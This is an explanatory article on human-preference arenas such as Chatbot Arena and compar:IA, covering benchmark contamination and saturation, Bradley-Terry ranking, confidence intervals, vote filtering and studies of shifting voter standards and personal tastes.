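# Human-preference arenas and interactive games as tests of language models

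## What is a human-preference arena, and why was one built?

A human-preference arena is a website that ranks language models by public votes on their answers. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models respond, and the visitor picks the better response. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the best-known example, Chatbot Arena, in 2023. It later became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena, though much of the research on it uses the original name.

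A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Developers train it further to follow instructions, after which it can hold a conversation, write software or draft a letter. Researchers measure how well it does these things with a benchmark, a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. An arena is an unusual kind of benchmark, and its design is best understood as a reaction to the usual kind.

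### Tests with an answer key

Most benchmarks are static, meaning that every model gets the same fixed questions. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a static benchmark as a list of prompts, a list of expected outputs and a function that scores a model's outputs against the expected ones. GSM8K contains mathematical word problems that take several steps to solve. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks, with the resulting programs run to see whether they work. Such tests cost little and anyone can repeat them, which is partly why they were still the most common kind when *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described the Berkeley platform's methods.

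Publishing a test online also means that a model may be trained on its questions before anyone tests it, because developers collect training text from the internet. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test questions or answers in training data. The copies can be exact or lightly reworded. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the training data contain a request for a program that recognises prime numbers, and the test contains the same request after a sentence telling the model that it is a helpful coding assistant. Researchers disagree about whether reworded copies should count as contamination, because it is hard to tell a model's memory from its reasoning in such cases. Many developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders often cannot check it for contamination.

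OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example of contamination. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems that engineers had already solved in public software projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some of the problems. In one case Gemini 3 Flash needed only the problem's identification number. OpenAI compared this to giving students the questions and solutions before an exam, and stopped reporting scores on the test. It found evidence that prior exposure made success more likely, but did not quantify how much of any model's score came from it.

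Even a test that no model has seen can fail by becoming saturated, which happens when the best models all score near the top and the small differences between their scores no longer show which is better. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured saturation in 60 benchmarks. For each one, it divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the uncertainty expected for a test of that size, then converted the result, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which runs from 0 to 1. For example, if the best model scores 92% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 90%, the paper's formula gives an uncertainty of about 9 percentage points. R is then about 0.22 and the index about 0.95, well within the paper's range for very high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation.

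That count needs some caution. To stop very large tests from dominating, the formula uses the square root of the number of questions, so a test of 400 questions is treated as if it had 20. This widens the uncertainty considerably. When the team used the full number of questions instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although their order from least to most saturated changed little. The index also flags tests on which the leading models cluster at a low score. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a better model may end it. If a test was sound, saturation can also mean that models have mastered the task.

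### Letting users ask and judge

Fresh questions would help with contamination and harder ones with saturation, but neither would help score requests that have no answer key. People ask chatbots for condolence letters, holiday plans and advice about a difficult colleague. In *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the blog post announcing the platform, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues pointed out that it is hard to write a program to judge the quality of such answers. Automatic scoring can go wrong even where correctness looks easy to check. When OpenAI had engineers review 138 of the SWE-bench Verified programming problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve, they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, and many of those tests rejected working programs.

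The Berkeley group had people judge the models and asked them only to choose the better of two responses. Chiang and colleagues said they collected comparisons instead of grades because thousands of strangers will not share a marking scheme. One person might give a response seven out of ten and another might give it five, but both can still say which of two responses they prefer. Zheng and colleagues also wanted a system that could rank many models in a single order without testing every possible pair thoroughly, and place a new model after relatively few trials. The platform now does this with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor one number for its strength.

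Each comparison is called a battle. The site sets no questions of its own, so the user can type any prompt. Two unnamed models answer side by side. If the user can't yet choose between them, they can write again, and the same two models keep answering until the user votes, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. The user can vote that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, the two tie, or both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, then draws a new pair for the next prompt.

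Hiding the names matters because a voter who knows that an answer comes from a famous company may judge the company instead of the answer. Arena's *FAQ* states that the ranking excludes votes cast after the names appear and votes from a separate mode where users choose the models. A model's answers can also reveal its identity, so Chiang and colleagues used a keyword filter to remove conversations that mentioned a model or its maker.

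Battles tend to be short. In the data Chiang and colleagues had gathered by January 2024, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most voters decided after a single exchange. Responses averaged 269 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly 200 English words.

This design partly addresses the weaknesses of static tests. A developer cannot train a model on questions that nobody has asked yet. LMArena reported in June 2025 that around 70% of each month's prompts were fresh and concluded that no model could prepare for them. That conclusion is too strong, because around 30% of the prompts were not fresh. Saturation also takes a different form, because the models compete with one another and there is no perfect score to reach. The voter's judgment replaces the answer key, which opens the test to any request, but nobody checks whether an answer is true unless the voter already knows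 or looks it up.

### Where an arena sits among other tests

Chiang and colleagues sorted benchmarks by whether the questions are fixed or live and whether the score depends on known answers or on human preference. The table follows their scheme and adds two newer tests, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench.

| | Known answers | Human preference, or an approximation of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed questions** | MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, HellaSwag | MT-Bench, AlpacaEval |
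| **Live questions** | Codeforces programming contests, annual exams, LiveBench, LiveCodeBench | Chatbot Arena |

HellaSwag tests common sense by asking for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval give a model a fixed set of open-ended requests and use GPT-4 as a cheaper substitute for a human judge. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench keep the answer key but regularly add recently released questions and programming problems, which reduces the risk of contamination but does not remove it. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that a recent publication date does not by itself prove that a test is uncontaminated.

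A test can keep adding new questions without asking anyone to vote, or use preferences with a fixed set of questions. Chatbot Arena combines new questions with preferences. Other tests can add new questions fairly easily, but an arena is distinguished by its judges, who are unpaid members of the public asking their own questions.

### From a student project to a company

LMSYS, the research collective behind Chatbot Arena, began collecting votes in April 2023 and published its first leaderboard on 3 May. The leaderboard ranked nine openly available models on about 4,700 votes, with LMSYS's own model, Vicuna, in first place. ChatGPT and Claude were not yet included. Chiang and colleagues reported around 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models by January 2024. By then, the companies that built the leading models were working with the platform.

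In September 2024 the platform moved to its own website. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) described the move as a way to give it more independence. In April 2025 its founders announced that it would become a company. Arena dates its latest name change to 28 January 2026. By then the site also ranked systems that make images and video, and Arena said it had outgrown the "LM" (language model) in its old name. In the same announcement, Arena reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries.

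Five months later the audience had doubled. *$100M in eight months*, a June 2026 post by the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 10 million monthly visitors, and 700 million conversations and 82 million votes over the platform's lifetime. Most conversations therefore produce no vote, though some take place in a mode without voting. The ranking for ordinary written conversation uses far fewer than 82 million votes. On 22 November 2026 it listed 427 models, based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Voting is free and unpaid. The company makes its money by selling evaluations to businesses, including the developers whose models it ranks, and by June 2026 its revenue was running at more than $100 million a year.

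The French government adopted the format in October 2024, when it opened compar:IA, a joint project of the Ministry of Culture and the state's digital affairs directorate. The first version reused Chatbot Arena's code, and comparisons work in much the same way, except that users can also react to single messages and the site reveals an estimate of each answer's energy use along with the models' names. compar:IA has a different purpose, which is to collect data in French on what people ask and which answers they prefer. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) explain in *compar:IA* that developers have little such data and that it helps in training models. English made up 77% of Chatbot Arena's early conversations and French less than 2%, while about 89% of compar:IA's prompts are in French.

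By 7 February 2026 the French site had gathered more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. It has published a ranking since November 2025, but Termignon and colleagues call the positions only indicative, because they depend on who uses the site and what they ask. Schools and universities use it heavily, and science and education are its most common topics. Any arena's ranking likewise reflects the preferences of the people who voted and the questions they asked.

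### What a vote might say about reasoning

People often want to know something narrower than which model the crowd prefers, namely how well a model reasons, and reasoning takes several forms:

- **Deductive reasoning** draws out what must follow from given premises. The museum never opens on Mondays and today is Monday, so there is no point in going.
- **Inductive reasoning** generalises or predicts from observations. The bus has come late on every rainy morning this month, so it will probably be late on the next one.
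- **Abductive reasoning** looks for the likeliest explanation of incomplete clues. The street is dry but one parked car is dripping, so somebody has probably just washed it.
- **Multi-hop reasoning** combines several pieces of information or several steps. A wedding guest works out when to leave home from the time of the ceremony, the train timetable and the length of the walk to the station.

These overlap in practice. A doctor who suspects an illness from a few symptoms (abduction) may then work out what a blood test should show if the suspicion is right (deduction), and the diagnosis takes more than one hop.

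A battle reduces all of this to one choice among four buttons. Suppose two models both solve a user's logic puzzle, one by working it out and the other because the puzzle was in its training data. The user sees two correct answers and may well choose between them on clarity or tone, so the vote may reveal little about how either model reasoned. Some researchers use games to examine reasoning more closely. GameArena, a 2024 project, records a model's reasoning step by step while it plays with a person.

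## How do votes become a ranking?

Chatbot Arena gives each language model a strength score, choosing the scores that together best fit all the votes. Ranking models by their share of wins would be simpler but unfair, because they face different opponents. A model that faced mostly weak opponents could win 70% of its battles and still be worse than one that faced the top models and won half.

### One number for each model

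The method goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, the Bradley-Terry model gives the chance that a voter prefers A's answer as:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Here exp is the exponential function, so equal strengths give exp(0) = 1 and a chance of one half. As A's lead grows, its chance of winning approaches 100% but never reaches it. The odds that A wins are exp(a − b), so each extra unit of strength multiplies them by about 2.7. Only differences between strengths matter, so adding 5 to every model's strength would change no prediction. The calculation therefore sets one model's strength at zero and measures the rest relative to it.

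Nobody can observe a model's strength directly, so Chiang and colleagues estimate strengths by maximum likelihood. They look for the strengths that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Suppose A and B meet 100 times and A wins 60. That record is about 7.5 times as probable if A's chance of winning a vote is 60% as it would be at 50%, and about 9.6 times as probable as it would be at 70%. The best estimate of A's chance is 60%, or odds of 1.5 (60 to 40). The difference in strength is the natural logarithm of those odds, about 0.405.

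With only two models, the fitted win rate is the observed one. With hundreds, a computer adjusts all the strengths together to minimize the total penalty across all votes. The penalty for a vote rises as the chance the formula gave the actual winner falls, from 0.11 at a 90% chance to 2.30 at 10%. The resulting strengths are the maximum-likelihood estimates. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, as Chiang, Li and colleagues (2023) explained in *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update*, the blog post announcing the method.

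### Adding a third model

If B also beats a third model, C, in 60 of 100 votes, then B leads C by another 0.405, and A leads C by about 0.81. The odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time. It can predict this even if voters have never compared A and C directly, so the platform can rank a new model before it has been compared with all the others.

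If A and C then meet 100 times and split the votes evenly, no three strengths can match all three results. The best fit therefore shrinks the gaps in strength between A and B and between B and C to about 0.134 each. The formula now predicts that A gets 53% of the votes against B (the actual figure was 60%), B gets 53% against C (60%) and A gets 57% against C (50%). Despite these errors, no other strengths would make the votes more probable.

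Preferences can run in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. If model A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each in 60 of 100 votes, the fit would give all three models the same strength and predict an even split in every pairing, although every pairing had a clear favourite.

### Reading the public score

The leaderboard does not show the raw strengths. It converts them to a scale borrowed from chess:

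rating = constant + 400 × strength / ln 10

The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.303, so one unit of strength equals about 174 points. A 60–40 split corresponds to a 70-point gap. In the example where A and C split their votes evenly, each step is only 23 points.

The constant moves all the scores up or down together and has no meaning of its own. In the sample output of LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software that calculates the leaderboards, Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first with 1124 points. Nobody should compare that number with a score on the public board, because the two scales can start from different places. The gaps are what translate into chances of winning a vote:

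| Gap in Arena score | Chance that the higher-rated model wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 7 | 51% |
| 39 | 56% |
| 70 | 60% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 400 | 91% |

In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, had 1520, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the leaderboard by the Chinese technology site IT之家. A lead of 7 points means that Carbon should win about 51 of every 100 votes between them. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was in 22nd place with 1488 points, but the formula still predicts that voters would choose it over Carbon 44 times in 100. Because a tie counts as half a win, Carbon's 56% could consist of 41 wins, 30 ties and 29 losses.

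### Why the platform dropped Elo

Chatbot Arena began with Elo ratings, which chess federations have used for decades. Elo uses the same curve to turn a rating gap into a chance of winning, but it updates the ratings after each game. The size of each update is a constant K multiplied by the difference between the actual result and the predicted one.

Suppose models A and B both start at 1000 points and K is 32. The formula gives each a 50% chance of winning the first vote. A wins, so A gains 16 points and B loses 16. The formula now gives A a 55% chance of winning the second vote, but B wins, so A loses about 17.5 points and B gains the same amount. Each model has won once, yet B is ahead by about 3 points because its win came later.

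Giving recent games more weight makes sense in chess, where players improve and decline. Chiang, Li and colleagues pointed out in December 2023 that most language models stay the same after release and that the platform had every past vote in one place, so there was no reason for the order of votes to affect the ratings. They had already been reducing this effect by shuffling the votes 1,000 times and recalculating the ratings each time, which produced stable scores but exaggerated their uncertainty. Switching to Bradley-Terry left the ranking almost unchanged and gave more accurate margins of error.

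Fitting all the votes at once also has a theoretical advantage. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) notes that the fitted score settles on a model's true strength, if one exists, while a score updated as votes arrive never does.

### Which pair to show next

Some votes are more informative than others. After 10,000 battles between the same two models, another one adds very little. The rule that Chiang and colleagues proposed picks each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote should reduce the uncertainty about its win rate:

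√(v / n) − √(v / (n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes the pair already has, and v measures how much its results vary. A pair with 100 votes is about 1,000 times as likely to come up as a pair with 10,000 votes and the same v.

To test the rule, the team fitted strengths to 213,576 real votes and then simulated new battles from those strengths. Estimating the win rates to a chosen precision took 4,400 votes with the rule and 6,800 with random pairing. The reduction was much smaller for the scores, which decide the ranking, with 16,400 votes needed instead of 17,200. The simulated voters followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the test could not show how the rule performs when real preferences depart from that formula.

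Showing some pairs more often than others would do little harm if the formula were exactly right, but it changes the ratings when the formula can't fit all the votes. In the example where A and C split their votes evenly, suppose that A–B and B–C have 1,000 votes each, still splitting 60–40, while A–C has only 100. The two larger pairings then outweigh the third, and the gaps between A and B and between B and C each come out at about 59 points instead of 23.

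Chiang and colleagues correct for this by weighting each vote in inverse proportion to the chance that the site would show that pair. If the site shows A–C a tenth as often as the other pairs, each A–C vote counts ten times as much, and the steps return to 23 points. The score then estimates how a model would do if every pair met equally often, but a few heavily weighted votes can move the result. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that margins of error widened when the company introduced an improved weighting scheme in July 2025.

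### How certain is a rank?

A score based on a limited number of votes might have been different with other voters. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that should capture the right value 95% of the time. If A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, the interval for the gap between their scores runs from about 1 point to about 140. Halving its width takes four times as many votes, so a leaderboard with closely matched models needs thousands of votes for each model.

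The simplest way to calculate these intervals assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula is correct. Chiang and colleagues instead chose "sandwich" intervals, which use the actual scatter of the votes around the formula's predictions. With enough votes, these intervals are valid even if the formula is only roughly right.

The intervals are valid for the best compromise, but not for every pairing. With a million votes in each pairing of A, B and C, the intervals around the 23-point steps would be very narrow, but the prediction that A beats C 57% of the time would still be wrong.

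The public leaderboard was slower to change. Until July 2025 it used the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the votes and recalculates the scores for each. Arena then switched to a direct formula, which gave nearly the same intervals with far less computing. The top of the board for 16 to 22 November 2026 looked like this:

| Model | Score | Interval | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | 1517–1537 | 4,262 |
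| Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 | 1515–1525 | 27,193 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 | 1504–1522 | 5,555 |
| Muse Wonder | 1511 | 1505–1517 | 16,158 |

LMArena now turns such intervals into a "rank spread", the best and worst places a model could plausibly hold. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. No interval lies entirely above Argon's, so Argon could be first. The intervals for Carbon, Neon and Muse Wonder all reach above 1515, the bottom of Argon's interval, so Argon could also be fourth. Using the rounded figures, Neon could be anywhere from first to about tenth or lower.

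The leaderboard used to show only each model's best possible rank, which favoured models with few votes and therefore wide intervals. Under that rule, Neon would have shared first place in its first week. The leaderboard now gives each model its own rank, based on its score, and shows the spread beside it.

Carbon's 7-point lead over Argon is within the margin of error. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the interval for the gap runs from about −4 to 18 points. The lead was 4 points a week earlier, when IT之家 reported scores of 1526 and 1522, and still 7 a week later. By then Argon had gained 1,663 votes, but IT之家 listed seven fewer votes for Carbon than before, so Carbon's interval had not narrowed.

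A model's rank depends on many scores at once, which makes a long leaderboard harder to rank reliably. If each of the 427 models on the November board has a separate 95% interval, about 21 of those intervals can be expected to miss the true score. Chiang and colleagues described wider intervals meant to contain all the scores together, and said that a formal ranking requires them. LMArena's sample output has the narrower kind, calculated one model at a time. A rank spread built from these is a useful guide, but the 95% guarantee does not cover the whole table.

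### Finding votes to throw out

All these calculations treat every vote as a real preference, although some visitors click at random or type nonsense. Chiang and colleagues devised a test that compares a person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs. Each vote adds to a running total, and unusual choices can add more. A choice that only one in ten earlier voters made can add 4.6, while a common choice adds little. The test checks the total at five random points in the person's first 100 votes, so that a cheat cannot time their behaviour around the checks.

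The team tested it on 25 ordinary users and 25 whose behaviour was obviously abnormal, such as sending "hi" 100 times. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 14 people, 13 of them correctly. It missed the other 12 abnormal users, mostly because they behaved normally some of the time. Someone trying to promote a particular model could deliberately do the same.

Half the voters in this trial were abnormal, which makes the flags look more reliable than they would be on a public website. If only one visitor in 100 were abnormal, a test with the same error rates would flag seven or eight ordinary voters for every abnormal one. The error rates are also rough, because the trial had only 50 people.

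In July 2025, Arena introduced stronger filters for conversations. One limits how many votes can come from the most frequently repeated prompts, and removes around 10% of all votes. Another removes conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4%. In September, Arena added a filter for statistically unusual voters, but its changelog doesn't give details of the test.

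### What the formula takes for granted

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each competitor has one fixed strength. Developers can break this assumption by changing a model without changing its name. Chiang, Li and colleagues originally pooled the votes for two versions of GPT-4. When they separated the votes, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, which implies that the older version would win 57% of the time. They could not tell whether users preferred the older version, because the voters might have changed in the meantime and that version had left the site before many newer rivals arrived. The team brought it back to collect fresh votes, and it was still doing well after the first 1,000.

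Giving each model a single strength also rules out circles like the one between A, B and C. Chiang and colleagues proposed an alternative score that allows for circles by averaging the results along every chain of pairings that leads to a model. Each model still gets only one number, so the circle would not be visible in the ranking. According to LMArena, the software behind the current leaderboards uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with optional extra terms.

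The prompts need to be comparable as well. If one model is better at programming and another at writing letters, their order depends on how many people ask for each task. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site had turned into battles partway through. These chats had longer, harder prompts and more programming, and Arena warned that scores might shift slightly as it added the votes.

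The new votes also favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model the user had already been talking to. Arena added a term to the formula for each of these biases to estimate them separately from the models' strengths. Style control treats the length and formatting of answers the same way. Neither of the new terms adjusts for the change in what people were asking.

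Votes can place all the models in one ranking only if a chain of battles connects them. If no such chain linked two groups of models, the votes couldn't measure the gap between the groups, and raising or lowering every strength in one group by the same amount wouldn't make the fit worse. A model that had won every vote would also be a problem, because a higher strength would always fit better and the calculation would never settle on a value. Arena keeps using old battles against models that are no longer on the leaderboard, which helps keep the remaining models connected, although removing models can still weaken those connections.

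## What do the votes measure well, and for whom?

Anyone building a chatbot for the public wants to know which answers people prefer. There is fairly good evidence that Arena votes provide information about this, but much weaker evidence that one ranking suits everybody.

### What people ask

Chiang and colleagues used software to sort Chatbot Arena users' prompts up to early 2024 into groups with similar meanings, and had GPT-4-Turbo name each group. They found 600 topics, including poetry, programming, mathematics and medical questions. The largest made up only 1% of the prompts, and most of the others less than 0.5%.

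Variety helps a ranking only if the prompts also bring out differences between models. The team compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4-Turbo, rather than human voters, judged the answers.

| Topic | GPT-4's win rate |
|---|---|
| Game programming in Python | 96.7% |
| Multi-threading in C and C++ | 86.7% |
| Database queries | 73.3% |
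| Poetry | 66.7% |
| Basic Python | 65.0% |
| Language analysis and wordplay | 58.3% |
| Travel plans | 58.3% |
| Film recommendations | 53.3% |

GPT-4 won nearly every time on game programming but only slightly more than half the time on film recommendations. That gap is far too large to be chance, although 30 prompts are too few to tell whether results on travel and films differ. The judge also came from the same family as one of the models being compared and may have favoured it. These are early results, developers have long since replaced the models, and a topic that separated models in 2024 may not separate today's leaders. But the results show that the size of a model's lead depends on what people ask.

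More recent prompts lean heavily towards programming. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted the prompts behind 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 into 400 topics, and about 30% concerned programming and software. More than 1,000 prompts were only greetings, such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of the battles over these greetings, even though the two replies were often nearly the same. Another 205 prompts asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a question that users share to test models. Chiang and colleagues had expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and the later prompts fit that description.

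### Do voters agree with experts?

Chiang and colleagues also asked graduate students at Berkeley to re-judge 160 battles. Each battle compared GPT-4-Turbo with either GPT-3.5-Turbo or the small open model Llama-2-13b. The students didn't know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

Voters and experts agreed in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the expert and the opponent. The two experts agreed with each other on 90% of the Llama battles and 79% of the GPT-3.5 battles. The team attributed most of the experts' disagreement to prompts with no correct answer. It estimated that voters agreed with experts 5 to 10 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, mostly because voters made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

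These rates look better than they are, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles. Two judges who picked it 81% and 89% of the time without reading the answers would still agree in about 75% of battles, leaving ties aside. Voters and the first expert favoured GPT-4-Turbo over Llama at those rates, and they agreed 73% of the time. In the other three comparisons between voters and an expert, agreement was roughly 5 to 12 points higher than such guessing would produce. The check was too small and one-sided to show how far anyone can trust a single vote between two closely matched models.

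The overall win rates are more reassuring:

| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Voters | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

Voters and experts chose the same overall winner both times, but voters gave it a smaller lead. Its lead over Llama was equivalent to about 250 points in Arena score among voters and 330 to 370 among experts.

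Random mistakes by voters would narrow the gap between two models without changing their order. If GPT-4-Turbo should win 88% of battles and one voter in ten clicks on the wrong answer, whichever model wrote it, its share falls to about 80%. More votes make the order clearer, which is the best argument for a large crowd of careless judges. The argument fails when the mistakes favour one kind of answer, such as a longer one, because more votes then only make the wrong result look more certain.

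### Stricter voters, steady comparisons

A ranking that combines old and new votes also depends on people judging in much the same way over time. Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse, but its developer may have changed it or the users may now expect more. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tried to separate these explanations using 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only battles between models that had not changed. These were either dated versions that their developers promised not to alter or open models that anyone could download as a single finished version. This left 106 models in 2,231 pairings.

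This comparison uses votes on the same pairing in different months, so the arrival of better models could not affect the result directly. The share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairings had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. Between those periods, the share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

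The rise does not seem to be due only to people asking harder questions. It was still 1.63 points a month after the researchers allowed for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty, and 1.30 points a month among easy prompts in English. It also appeared in periods between changes to the website's design, and among open and commercial models separately. The vote records contain no text, so the researchers could not rule out a subtler change in what people asked.

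The voters themselves had become stricter. The researchers could roughly track individual voters using a code derived from their internet address. The same voter's share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month, and by 2.30 points a month when the voter saw the same pairing again. Newcomers also became stricter. The share of first recorded votes that rejected both answers rose by 1.25 points a month.

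When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, and that share showed no trend from January to August 2024. The 95% interval allows for a change of about 2 points in either direction over those months, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. In the first months of 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points, then settled at 4 to 6 points below its starting level. The 2024 figures are better evidence because few people were voting in early 2023, and on only a few models.

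Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model of a voter. Suppose someone would score two answers 6 and 5 out of 10 and accepts anything that scores at least 4. They vote for the first answer. A year later they expect at least 7, so they reject both, although they still think the first is better. People can choose between two answers by comparing them, but to decide whether an answer is good enough they need a standard, which they seem to build from everything similar they have seen.

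A rising standard can still change the ranking, however. It turns some votes for a winner into rejections, and if most of those votes would have gone to the stronger model, that model's share of the remaining votes would fall. This did not happen much in the 2024 votes.

Stricter voting can still narrow the gap between models' scores. In this study's ratings, a "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each model. If the stronger model wins two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner, and those votes fall from 70% to 56% of the total, its lead shrinks from about 83 points to 66 even though neither model has changed. The share of such votes fell by roughly that much in 2024.

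Researchers can also use unchanged models to correct for rising standards. If the share of "both are bad" votes in one model's battles goes up from 15% to 21%, the model may seem to have declined. But if the share has also gone up by 5 points in battles between other unchanged models, only 1 point of the rise remains after the correction. Chen and colleagues made this correction for 18 models, estimating the general rise for each model from battles that did not include it. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 appeared to be getting worse, and the average rise was 1.40 points a month. Afterwards the average was 0.19, although three models still showed a significant rise and one a significant fall.

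An arena could do this deliberately by keeping a few unchanged models in circulation. It would still need to publish the uncorrected figure, because the correction also removes any change that comes from people needing more from a chatbot. The study also cannot show that better models caused the stricter voting, because average model quality rose almost exactly in step with time. Voters may also have become better at spotting flaws without expecting more.

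### One ranking, many tastes

A stable average can hide disagreement among voters. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that fitting one Bradley-Terry model to everybody's votes treats differences in taste as noise around a shared ranking. Chatbot Arena had too few votes per person to rank the models separately for each user. By January 2024, its users had cast fewer than three votes each on average.

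In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked the models separately for 115 of the most active users, each with at least 25 battles, and compared those rankings with the overall one. Their correlation measure is 1 when two rankings match, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.43 with Elo ratings but only 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model, where 57% of the users scored below 0.1. The researchers concluded that the general ranking is actively misleading for most people choosing a model.

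Their data cannot support such a strong conclusion. These users asked 59 different questions on average, and with 20 models, each person saw each model only about six times. Even someone who shared the crowd's tastes exactly would produce a jumbled ranking from so few votes. The researchers could have simulated people who all agreed with the general ranking and measured how low the correlations fell by chance, but they reported no such test.

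The gap between Elo and Bradley-Terry also suggests noise. With only a handful of battles per model, Bradley-Terry can give an extreme score to a model that happened to win or lose them all, while Elo moves each score only a little at a time. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest instead that Bradley-Terry picks up individual tastes that Elo smooths away, but when Chatbot Arena switched from Elo to Bradley-Terry, with far more votes, its ranking hardly changed.

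These data may still contain some real differences in taste. The team predicted people's personal scores from the topics they asked about and the way they wrote. Compared with using the average of other people's scores, this reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry. However, the test covered only 18 people, and the team chose its prediction method by how well it did on those same 18, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be for new users.

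Even if people have different favourites, they may lose little by using the overall favourite. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) studied this in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, using 128,317 battles in English. Their statistical model of voting lets each person give different weight to an answer's accuracy, its style and the language model that wrote it. Another language model scored the accuracy. Voters valued accuracy most, which supports the case for arenas, although its importance varied widely from person to person.

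The researchers then used their model to predict the effect of choosing answers to suit each person. Among ten candidates, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best for the average user, but 53% of users would have done better with another model. Giving everyone their own best model would beat giving everyone Gemini only 55% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 35 Arena points. Choosing among the ten models' finished answers to suit both the person and the prompt raised the figure to 65%, or about 108 points. Much of the benefit therefore comes from knowing what a person wants from a given prompt, which even a personal ranking of models can't show. These figures are predictions, and nobody has voted on answers chosen this way.

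### Age and language

Arena's public data make it hard to tell which groups of people disagree. According to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), the votes released for April to July 2025 include nothing about voters' age or background, so researchers can group the votes only by the language of the prompt.

For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited and paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models, in a project called HUMAINE. The researchers chose participants by age, ethnicity and politics, then weighted the results to match each country's census. Participants picked their own topics, as they do on Chatbot Arena, but had to exchange at least three messages with a pair of models before judging, and both models received the same messages. All three researchers work for Prolific, a company that supplies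 paid research participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that volunteers are not enough.

Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. It came fifth among Americans aged 55 and over and tenth among Britons of that age.

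Such shifts in rank can exaggerate the change in preference, because many of the 28 models had overlapping scores and a small change could move one of them several places. The top of the ranking was clearer. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best, and also led among the older groups in both countries.

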